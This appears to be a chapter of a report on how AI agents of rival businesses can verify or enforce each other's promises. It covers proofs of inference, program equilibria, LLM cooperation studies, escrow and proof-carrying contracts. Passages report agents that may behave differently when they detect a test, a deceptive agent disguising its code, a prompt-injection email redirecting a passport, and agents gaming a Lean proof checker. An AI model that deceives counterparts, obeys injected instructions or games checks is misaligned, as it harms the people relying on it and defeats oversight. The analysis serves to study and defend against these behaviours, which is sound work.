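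Providers could reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) includes one such run on a 70-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses sampling, and checks the model in its ordinary form instead of a whole-number version. But at its default settings, it could accept a response even if almost half of the computation was wrong.

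### The same model with a different prompt

Two versions of the wholesaler's agent could use the same model with different prompts. One prompt is "Hold every quote until it expires", and the other adds "unless the buyer has no other supplier". On an ordinary morning, both agents would reply "85, good until noon". Neither an attestation that covered only the model nor a commitment to the weights would distinguish them. Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments showed that prompts can have large effects.

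The wholesaler could commit to its prompt as well. Song includes hidden prompts in the commitment, so a provider can't change them without publishing a new commitment. The shop would then know that the prompt was the same as last week, but not what was in it. It also wouldn't know about instructions that reached the agent another way, such as a note in its memory that this shop never checks other prices. This morning's proof would still be valid for this morning's reply even if an update changed the agent again this afternoon.

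Proofs would still make the shop's tests more reliable. The shop could send the wholesaler's agent 300 staged conversations in which it has no alternative, and require a proof that the committed model and prompt produced each answer. At Sable's price, proofs for 300 conversations of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $19 and take one GPU nearly eight hours. The wholesaler could no longer pass the test by substituting a better-behaved model. But the agent might still recognise the test, and the shop would learn only about situations it had thought to stage.

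### Checking the reasons an agent gives

The shop's agent could also ask the wholesaler's agent how it would behave. A reply that it always honours its quotes proves very little, because an agent can easily write that whether or not it is true. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tried to make such explanations more credible by having agents state part of their reasoning as specific claims that the other side can check.

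In their experiment, a trader agent proposed trades and a risk-manager agent approved or rejected them. Both ran on GPT-4.1. The trader could attach claims about its intent, its confidence and whether it was within two risk limits, along with a short explanation. The risk manager audited proposals at random and checked between one and four of the claims. The researchers looked especially at borderline trades, which followed the rules but came close to the limits.

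With the claims attached, the risk manager approved 96% or more of the borderline trades. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every proposal. At most 1.2% of the approved trades broke the rules. Much of the difference in approvals comes from the experiment's design, which required the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that came without claims.

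Bańka and Chudziak also argue that the threat of an audit kept the trader honest, but their own formula casts doubt on this. Suppose a trader gains *V* if a false claim succeeds and loses *L* if an audit catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Leaving aside the small cost of writing the claims, lying doesn't pay if:

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* ≤ 0, or *p* ≥ *V*/(*V* + *L*)

To remove the incentive to lie, the risk manager would have to catch at least a third of false claims when the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, and two thirds when the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. It audited only 30% of proposals in these tests, so lying should have been worthwhile in both cases. Yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules, respectively, and the rate was also below 1% with no audits. GPT-4.1 may have been fairly honest in this role, so the experiment is weak evidence about an agent whose owner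 wants it to deceive.

For the shop, the method would work best on claims about facts. An auditor can check the stock records if the wholesaler's agent claims to have 40 cases, but there may be no record to check if it claims that its price doesn't depend on whether the shop has another supplier. Bańka and Chudziak assume that an audit always reveals the truth. They also acknowledge that their format can't express conditional statements, so it couldn't handle the shop's conditional question about the quote of 85.

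### What the wholesaler would have to disclose

The shop can study past deals without the wholesaler's help, but most of the other evidence requires cooperation:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the wholesaler must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| *n* past deals without a failure | A failure rate below about 3/*n* in similar deals, with 95% confidence | Nothing beyond the deals themselves |
| *n* staged tests without a failure | The same limit for the staged situation, if the agent doesn't recognise the test or change afterwards | Access to the agent or an identical copy |
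| Statistical test of the model | The answers look like those of a known model | The model's name and direct access to it |
| Remote attestation | The measured software handled this message | The code, or an independent auditor's report on it |
| Proof of inference | The committed model produced this reply from this input | A commitment to the weights, and the full input or a commitment to its hidden parts |
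| Claims with random audits | The facts that the auditor checked were true | The claims and the records behind them |

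## Does it help if agents can read each other's strategies?

Even after hundreds of staged orders, the print shop has to guess how the wholesaler's agent would act in a situation the shop didn't test. The wholesaler could reduce the guesswork by publishing the rule its agent follows, such as "keep the deal if the shop's agent will keep it, and cheat otherwise". If the shop published its rule too, each agent could read the other's before acting.

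In theory, letting agents read each other's strategies allows two companies that would otherwise cheat each other to keep a deal, even if they will never trade again and no court will enforce it. But real agents run on models that nobody can read in this way, so the idea helps mainly with the parts of a deal that a company can hand over to a short, public program.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

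In the prisoner's dilemma from the paper sale, each side gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both cheat. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call keeping the deal "cooperating". Suppose each company submits a program to choose for it, and each program receives the other's text before choosing. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither company could gain by submitting a different one.

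The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea under that name in 2004. His best-known example is a program that McAfee had already described in 1984, according to Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*:

```python
def copy_checker(other_program, this_program):
    if other_program == this_program:
        return "cooperate"
    return "cheat"
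```

If both companies submit this program, both get 3. In the ordinary game, the wholesaler could go from 3 to 5 by cheating because the shop's choice stayed the same. Here, if the wholesaler submits any other program, the shop's program cheats, and the wholesaler gets 1 by cheating or 0 by cooperating.

Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain a wide range of outcomes, provided each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Some are unfair. For example, the programs could require the shop to cooperate every time and the wholesaler only 60% of the time. The wholesaler would average 3.8 and the shop 1.8, but the shop would still accept because refusing would leave it with 1. The companies would therefore have to bargain over which program to submit.

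The copy-checker is also brittle. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that a single extra space would break it. Rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, cheat; otherwise cooperate" would also break it, although the meaning is the same. Two companies that wrote their own versions would cheat each other even though both wanted to cooperate. They could agree on the exact text in advance, but then neither could correct its program unless the other made the same correction.

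### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proposed a sturdier program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise cheats. The spacing and wording of the other program's code don't matter, because the proof is about what that program does.

When two of these programs meet, they seem to go round in circles, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this:

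1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. Each program would find it, learn that the other cooperates, and cooperate too. So if S is provable, S is true.
3. The programs' proof system can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it can prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a proof system can prove that sentence about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
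5. A proof of S therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Step 4 is strange because a consistent proof system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even though this may seem obvious. It can prove that a particular statement is true if provable only when it can prove the statement itself.

A real program also has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, as long as both limits are high enough. The limits don't have to match.

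This program is safe to use against an unknown opponent. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove that it never cooperates with a program that cheats it, assuming its proof checker makes no mistakes.

They also examine its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will cheat. With a long enough search, two of these programs cheat each other, even though their rule sounds more generous, because the five steps above also work if S is "both programs cheat". If the search is too short, such as one that checks only proofs of up to 10 characters, the program finds nothing and cooperates even with a program that always cheats. A company could easily publish this version in good faith and get a worse result than it would with the original.

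### Copying what the other program would do

A program could also skip the proofs, run the other program to see what it does, and copy the result. But two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this by having the program cooperate straight away with a small probability ε:

```python
def grounded_copier(other_program, this_program):
    if random() < 0.1:          # this is epsilon
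        return "cooperate"
    return run(other_program, against=this_program)
```

Suppose both companies submit this program. The shop's copy has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs the wholesaler's program, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs the shop's program again. Eventually one of these runs ends with "cooperate", and every earlier run copies it. This takes an average of (1 − ε)/ε extra runs, or 9 when ε is 0.1.

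If the wholesaler instead submits a program that always cheats, the shop's program cooperates with probability ε and cheats the rest of the time. The wholesaler can expect:

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

With ε at 0.1, an agent that always cheats gets 1.4, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Always cheating remains worse than cooperating as long as ε is below 0.5.

The limit on ε is lower against a program that cheats only some of the time. If the wholesaler's program cooperates with probability *p*, the shop's program cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the wholesaler's expected payoff is 1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*. With ε at 0.4, always cheating would earn 2.6, but cooperating 80% of the time would earn 3.016, slightly more than the 3 from full cooperation. With these payoffs, ε must be at most a third to remove every incentive to cheat. A smaller ε reduces the gain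 from cheating but takes longer. At 0.01, a program that always cheats would earn 1.04 on average, but two honest programs would need an average of 99 extra runs.

Rival developers are unlikely to choose the same method, so it matters whether the methods work together. The proof-searching program and the grounded copier cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld proved in 2022, but the copy-checker cooperates with neither.

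Some pairs of programs still fail to cooperate. PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, deliberately cheats any program that cooperates with everyone, leaving that program's company with 0. In Oesterheld's version, PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and is sufficiently likely to cheat a constant cheat. The grounded copier with ε at 0.1 cheats a constant cheat 90% of the time, so a PrudentBot that required 95% would cheat the grounded copier, although both could have had 3.

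The grounded copier may also never stop running when three companies deal with each other. Each program would have to run the other two, so with ε at 0.1, every run would start 1.8 more on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which makes them stop at the same depth.

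### Weights, prompts and secrets

The programs above are a few lines long, but the strategy of an agent built on a language model is spread across billions of weights, which another agent can't usefully read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this a "representational bottleneck". Proofs may not get around it, since it may be impossible to prove things about what a large neural network will output, as Cooper and colleagues note.

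Running the other agent is more promising, since the shop doesn't need to understand a program to see what it does. But the shop would need a copy of the wholesaler's agent, including its instructions and its model, which the lab that built it probably keeps secret. The agent also mustn't be able to tell a simulated deal from a real one, or it might cooperate in the simulation and then cheat in the real sale.

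Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "programs" in such a game could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Another agent can read a prompt, but the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different models. Sharing the wholesaler's prompt may also reveal its limit of 60.

There are good reasons to keep a bargaining strategy secret. Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview that trading firms don't reveal how their bots work, because trading is usually close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Haggling over the price of paper is also close to zero-sum, and publishing the shop's program can lose the shop money even if the program doesn't reveal its limit. If the program raises the shop's offer whenever the seller refuses, a seller who has read it will keep refusing.

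Keeping a deal is different from bargaining, because both sides gain if each can see that the other will keep it. The shop loses nothing by publishing the rule "pay in full if the paper matches the order", and reading it gives the wholesaler more reason to send the right paper. So a company could keep its agent's bargaining private and publish only the program that carries out the deal.

### Can language models write and read such programs?

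An agent could therefore submit a short program to act for it, and the other side would only need to read that program, not the model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. To stop models from relying on names that hinted at a strategy's behavior, the researchers removed the comments and replaced the class names in a "masked" version, and scrambled nearly all the names in an "obfuscated" version. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct on masked code and 84.2% on obfuscated code.

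These are good scores for a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better. But o4-mini still misjudged about 29 of the masked programs, and the test was easier than the problem a shop faces. It asked only how a program treats a partner that never cheats, while the shop also wants to know what the program does when it has a chance to cheat. Models were also less accurate on programs that make random choices, such as the grounded copier.

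Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, but had different orders:

- **Cooperative agents** were to maximise their score without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- **Selfish agents** were simply to maximise their score.
- **Deceptive agents** could also mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

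Each match had 10 stages. At each stage, both agents studied the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs then played each other, and each could read the other's current code. The two games were the prisoner's dilemma, repeated for 10 rounds, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

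All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents took advantage of them, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents overall.

One deceptive agent shows how readable code can still mislead. Its plan for the Coin Game was to predict the opponent's next move, and it told the programmer to hide this behind harmless-looking names, a decoy function and a comment about a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program had no decoy or comment, and a careful reader could have worked out what it did. But a reader who trusted the names might have missed it. (Comments in code could also carry a prompt injection, since the other side's model reads them.)

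Readable code doesn't guarantee that honest agents win. The researchers calculated which types would last in a mixed population if those that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

It isn't clear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs relied on reading each other's code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up using simple rules similar to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat works without access to the opponent's code because the two sides meet repeatedly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a single sale between strangers, where readable programs would help most.

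In a smaller test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate if the other's code looked similar enough. The two programs in each pair had no chance to coordinate, yet they cooperated in 85.5% of moves over 10 games of 20 rounds. This approach looks much more robust than the copy-checker, but the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, which could produce the same result without comparing code.

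Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one program in response to another, using scores and software test results as feedback. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid game about gathering food together. The players in these games mainly had to coordinate, so the results don't show that the method can stop a player from profiting by cheating.

For the paper sale, a short program is useful only if it controls what happens. The shop's program could release the payment, but no program can stop the wholesaler's warehouse worker from loading a cheaper grade of paper. Someone also has to tell the shop's program whether the right paper arrived. Each side also has to know that the published program is the one running, which remote attestation can show. Attestation suits this case well because a short public program has no secrets to protect and anyone can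 read the code being measured.

### Agents that know they are alike

Two agents might also cooperate without reading each other's strategies, if each knows that the other thinks as it does. Suppose the shop's agent and the wholesaler's agent nearly always make the same decision. Then the wholesaler's agent will probably cooperate if the shop's agent does, and cheat if the shop's agent cheats.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate because a similar agent will probably make the same choice. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning, since the agent's own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Under causal decision theory, the agent should cheat, because its choice doesn't cause the other agent to do anything and cheating gives it a better outcome whatever the other agent does.

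Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested which way language models lean. They told nine models that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. In this version, both players got 2 for cooperating and 1 for cheating, and a lone cheat got 3 and left the other player 0. If a player who switches from cooperating to cheating expects the other to switch too with probability *b*, cheating is worth:

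*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*

This is less than 2 when *b* is above one half, so an agent that reasons this way should cooperate with a player more than 50% similar to it. The models' actual choices varied a great deal:

| Model | Choices as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating, starting somewhere between 60% and 80% |
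| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then fell back to never |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level |

Each figure comes from only 10 samples, but the difference between six of the models and GPT 5.4 mini is too large to be chance. It is also a problem for deals between labs, because if a Gemini agent and a GPT agent both learned that they were 90% similar, the Gemini agent would cooperate and the GPT agent would cheat it. Similarity scores help only if both models respond to them in the same way.

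The six models' written reasoning was mostly about maximising their own score and seldom about the players' combined benefit, so kindness alone doesn't explain their cooperation. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, so this kind of cooperation may become more common.

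Someone still has to measure how similar the models are. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers on existing tests, none of which measured how a model would treat a supplier. When the similarity scores came from personality or moral questions, the models achieved roughly 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the scores came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, the answers differed so much that the models cheated each other almost every time.

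The models were poor at judging whether a score was meaningful. Even when told that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. When models rated each other's similarity themselves, they also gave high ratings, even on the academic questions where their answers had differed widely.

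A dishonest wholesaler could exploit this by telling the shop's agent that the two are 95% similar and then sending the cheaper paper. Real similarity can also hurt the shop if it helps the town's two wholesalers keep their prices high.

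## Can a promise between two agents be made binding?

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has again promised to hold its price of 85 until noon, and the print shop's other supplier has run out. The shop can try to predict whether the agent will keep the promise by testing it, identifying its model or reading its published rule. Alternatively, the two companies could restrict what the agent can do, or make the wholesaler lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. The shop would then need to know much less about the agent.

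A promise between two agents can be made binding in several ways. Two of them involve escrow, in which a third party holds money until someone meets a condition. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can hold and release the money itself.

| Method | Who enforces the promise | What they can enforce | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | A court or arbitrator, afterwards | Almost any promise, even a vague one | The court, and the other company's ability to pay |
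| Escrow | Whoever holds the money | Payment on an agreed condition | The holder, and whoever judges the condition |
| Smart contract | A program on a blockchain | Digital payments on conditions the program can check | The code, the blockchain and any outside source of facts |
| Rule-checked messages | A program between the agents | The form, order and numbers of the messages | The program and whoever runs it |
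| Proof-checked actions | A program that controls the agent's tools | Precise limits on what those tools do | The program, its description of the tools and the wording of the limits |

### Suing over an agent's promise

The shop can't sue the agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an agent faces no meaningful consequence for breaking a contract except termination. The shop would have to sue the wholesaler, which might reply that no human at the company agreed to the contract.

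That defence is weak. The 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) offers for countries to adopt, allows a contract to be valid even if no person reviewed the machines' actions, and even if its terms are in computer code. A machine's action counts as the action of whoever used it, unless the two sides agreed on another procedure, and it still counts if the outcome was unexpected. Australian law already protects contracts between automated systems in a similar way, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

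It is harder to decide whether a promise is binding when an agent makes it by mistake. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sells the case for 0.85 instead of 85. An optional article in UNCITRAL's text would stop the shop from relying on that sale if the wholesaler couldn't reasonably have expected it and the shop should have realised this. If the agent instead sold the case for 55, below the wholesaler's limit of 60, the wholesaler would probably have to deliver, because the shop had no way to know the price was below the limit.

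Two companies that trade often can settle such questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for the European Law Institute, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The outcome may fall outside the purposes in the contract, be one the parties couldn't reasonably have expected, or depart from the user's own settings. The sale at 55 would be unexpected under the third definition but perhaps not under the first, so the definition the companies choose could decide who bears the loss.

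The same draft lets companies list the systems each side may use and treat the use of any other as a breach. This would give the shop a remedy if the wholesaler secretly switched to another model, although the shop would first have to find out.

A court also has to work out what the agents agreed to. If the deal was for paper "by Thursday", a judge would normally ask what the parties meant, but perhaps neither owner read the message. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that agency law can establish whose act it was but not what a clause means when the principal never thought about it.

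The builder or lab may also be responsible if its software was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, covers software and AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that courts can presume a defect if a company withholds technical evidence they have ordered it to disclose. The directive compensates only individuals, so it wouldn't help a print shop that had overpaid.

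The main difficulty for small sales is the cost of enforcement. If the wholesaler's agent promises 85 and then charges 99, the shop loses 14, which is too little to justify going to court. For high-value deals, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies agree in advance on an arbitrator, standards of evidence and a cancellation period. It adds that these remedies work only at human speed.

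### Holding the money until delivery

Escrow deals with the worry that one side will perform and the other won't. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describe a smart contract that agents can use for this. A sale of paper would go as follows:

1. The shop's agent creates a job, names an evaluator and sets an expiry time.
2. The agents agree on 85, and the shop's agent pays that amount into the smart contract.
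3. The wholesaler sends the paper, and its agent submits a reference to the delivery.
4. The evaluator either accepts the delivery, which releases the money to the wholesaler, or rejects it, which returns the money to the shop.
5. If the job expires before the evaluator decides, anyone can trigger a refund to the shop.

Step 5 protects the shop from a wholesaler that never delivers, but it also applies after the wholesaler has delivered. If the evaluator does nothing until the deadline, the shop keeps the paper and gets its money back. The draft lets the buyer act as evaluator, which would make this very easy to exploit. A wholesaler should therefore insist on an independent evaluator and a generous deadline.

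For some digital work, the evaluator can be a program. In an example from *The Agent Economy*, one agent hires another to run a computation, and the smart contract pays when it receives a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. But someone has to inspect physical goods, such as a box of paper, and both companies have to trust that evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly control it, or flood the pool of candidates with fake ones.

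An escrow can also hold deposits, which change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier paper sale. Suppose each side pays in a deposit *D* and loses it if the evaluator catches it cheating, which happens with probability *q*. (The forfeited money goes to neither side, and honest sides always get theirs back.) Cheating is now worth:

- 5 − *qD*, against 3 for keeping the deal, if the other side keeps it
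- 1 − *qD*, against 0 for keeping the deal, if the other side cheats

Keeping the deal is better in both cases if *qD* is greater than 2. A deposit just above 2 is enough if the evaluator catches every cheat, but the deposit has to exceed 4 if it catches only half.

### Checking messages against bargaining rules

Escrow controls the payment but not the bargaining that leads to it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao put a program between two agents to check their messages against formal rules. The rules, which they designed to fit inside A2A's messages, supply some of the vocabulary that A2A lacks. Every message must be an offer, an acceptance of a particular offer, or a rejection that ends the talks. The agents must take turns, and neither can change the deadline.

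If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender and sets the task to "input required". If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the program delivers it with a warning. The companies could presumably add a rule against raising a quote before it expires, which would cover the promise to hold 85 until noon.

Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but is worth only 300, or 75% of the maximum. They ran 30 trials in each condition with two of Meta's Llama models:

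| Model | Condition | Trials that ended in a deal | Average value of deals, out of the maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules, unchecked | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules, unchecked | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
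| Llama 4 Scout | Rules, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Every negotiation under the structured rules ended in a deal, but so did nearly all the free conversations. When the researchers read the smaller model's three failed conversations, they found that two were agreements their software had missed. Thirty deals in a row are also consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%.

The rules alone had already brought agreement to 100%, so the checking program had no failures to prevent. Its clearest benefit was making the smaller model's results more consistent. The improvement for the larger model was small enough to be due to chance, and its average deal was slightly worse with checking. On average, the smaller model's deals were worth little more than an equal split in all three conditions.

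### The second-price auction

Albayaydh and Zhao also tested a second-price auction, in which honesty should be the best strategy. Everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid those amounts, the third wins, pays 65 and gains 25.

To see why an agent should bid its true value, call that value *v* and the highest rival bid *p*. If the agent wins, it gains *v* − *p*, whatever its own bid was.

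- Bidding above *v* makes a difference only if *p* falls between *v* and the bid. The agent then wins but pays more than the item is worth to it.
- Bidding below *v* makes a difference only if *p* falls between the bid and *v*. The agent then loses an item it could have bought at a profit.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows that an agent can find the best bid by comparing each bid only with its neighbours. Raising a bid from *b* to *b* + 1 changes the agent's gain by *v* − *b* if the highest rival bid is exactly *b*, and otherwise changes nothing. So raising the bid never hurts while *b* is below *v*, and never helps once *b* is above *v*.

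The print shop could run this auction in reverse by asking wholesalers for their lowest prices and paying the winner the second-lowest bid. If two wholesalers have limits of 60 and 70 and bid honestly, the first one sells at 70. It can safely bid its real limit because its bid doesn't set the price it receives. But it has to trust whoever runs the auction, because a dishonest shop could invent a rival bid of 61 and pay that instead of 70. Albayaydh and Zhao's rules keep bids secret until the auction closes and make bidders commit to them in advance, which prevents late changes but not invented bidders.

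In 30 auctions per model, the item always went to the agent that valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning agent bid its true value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm here because the next agent valued the item at only 65. But an agent that bid 75 would have missed a profitable purchase if a rival had bid 80.

Llama 4 Scout's perfect score shows little about how it would bid with other values. Its winning bid was 90 in all 30 trials, so they seem to have repeated a single auction.

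Models from other labs have made similar mistakes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of what the item was worth to it whether the winner paid the first, second or third-highest bid, although bidding below value makes sense only when the winner pays the highest bid. Newer models more often worked out the truthful bid or simply stated it. It also helped to raise the price step by step, so that each agent only had to decide when to drop out. In that format, all four older model families planned to drop out once the price reached a threshold.

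In a third task in Albayaydh and Zhao's study, three agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs within six rounds. Only one of 24 trials succeeded, and the researchers ran out of access to the models before they could finish. They also found that their code gave the agents the same instructions in every condition, so the task couldn't have tested the effect of the rules.

This small study suggests that A2A can carry formal bargaining rules, and that a rule rewarding honesty doesn't guarantee that a model will be honest. It offers no evidence about rival labs' agents, because each model bargained only with copies of itself. The researchers didn't measure how much delay or cost the checking added, and they acknowledge that their program can't detect manipulation in a message that follows the rules.

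### A travel contract with a proof for every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, restrict what an agent does as well as what it writes. Their agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents that the contract protects. The agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools and must attach a mathematical proof each time it uses one. Both sides can use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running.

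In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract sets three limits:

- The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a model and a prompt that both sides chose when they signed. A separate 300 euros sits in escrow as the agency's payment.

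Each action then goes through the same steps:

1. The agent requests an action, such as booking Hotel Aurora for up to 900 euros, and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock writes out the statement that the proof has to establish.
3. A proof checker tests whether each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. (The published version uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.)
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.

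Let *C*(*s*) mean that situation *s* obeys the contract, and let *D*(*s*, *s′*) mean that the action could lead from *s* to *s′*. Leaving out changes that happen during checking, the statement in step 2 is:

for every *s* that fits what the agent can see, and every *s′*: if *C*(*s*) and *D*(*s*, *s′*), then *C*(*s′*)

In words, the action must keep to the contract whatever happens and whatever is true of the things the agent can't see. The Airlock also requires at least one possible *s′*, because otherwise the statement would be true for any action that the tool's description didn't cover. For the first hotel, the proof only has to show that 0 + 900 is at most 2,000 and that the hotel's rating of 8 is at least 7.

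The agency's agent in the example isn't honest. It first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the statement is false and the agent can't prove it. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first answer.

Later, the agent receives an email with a prompt injection instructing it to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, but the Airlock blocks the attempt because that address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock checks only what the action would do, so it works without detecting the injection or having information about the commission.

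The agent then claims its payment too early, and the Airlock refuses because the visa is still pending. Once the visa arrives, the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, and the Airlock releases the 300 euros without asking the family. This protects the agency from a customer who invents a complaint to avoid paying. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the escrow back.

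A simpler program could enforce a fixed rule, such as a maximum of 600 euros a night. That would keep three nights under 2,000 euros, but it would also block a plan to spend 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the others. With proofs, the agent can follow any plan it can show stays within the total.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's limits hold from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it offers, even if it is trying to cheat. The Airlock pays the escrow only if the goal has been met. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts either the payment or the agreed termination by then.

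The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's honesty or intelligence, but it does make assumptions about everything around it:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that 2,100 is within the budget |
| The descriptions of the tools cover everything they can do | A booking adds a fee that its description left out |
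| The Airlock's records match the world | The hotel cancels a room that the records show as booked |
| The agent is isolated | The agent has its own login to the payment account |
| The Airlock runs as designed and can keep the contract safe between actions | It begins the refund after the deadline |
| The contract captures what the parties meant | The agent books three good hotels in the wrong town |

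The Airlock cannot enforce the budget alone. Before it asks a payment service to authorise a payment, it records the maximum amount. If the recorded amounts add up to 2,000 or less, the charges will too, provided that no payment is authorised for more than its recorded amount or charged for more than its authorised amount. The Airlock can guarantee the first condition, but the second depends on the payment service respecting its own limits.

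The checker also has to test the right statement. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation, so that a trivial proof appeared to establish something harder. To prevent this, the Airlock writes the statement itself instead of accepting the agent's version.

The last assumption is the easiest to get wrong. In the example, the goal requires a visa and a hotel room for each night, but the formula doesn't require the rooms to be in the same town. A careful family would add that requirement but might still forget another. The contract also doesn't make the agency act in the family's interest. Its agent could choose whichever hotel rated 7 or above paid the highest commission, just as an agent with a payment mandate capped at 100 could pay 99.

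The theorem also does not guarantee that the family will get a holiday. If the agent did nothing for 30 days, it would break none of the limits, and the family would get its 300 euros back but have nowhere to stay.

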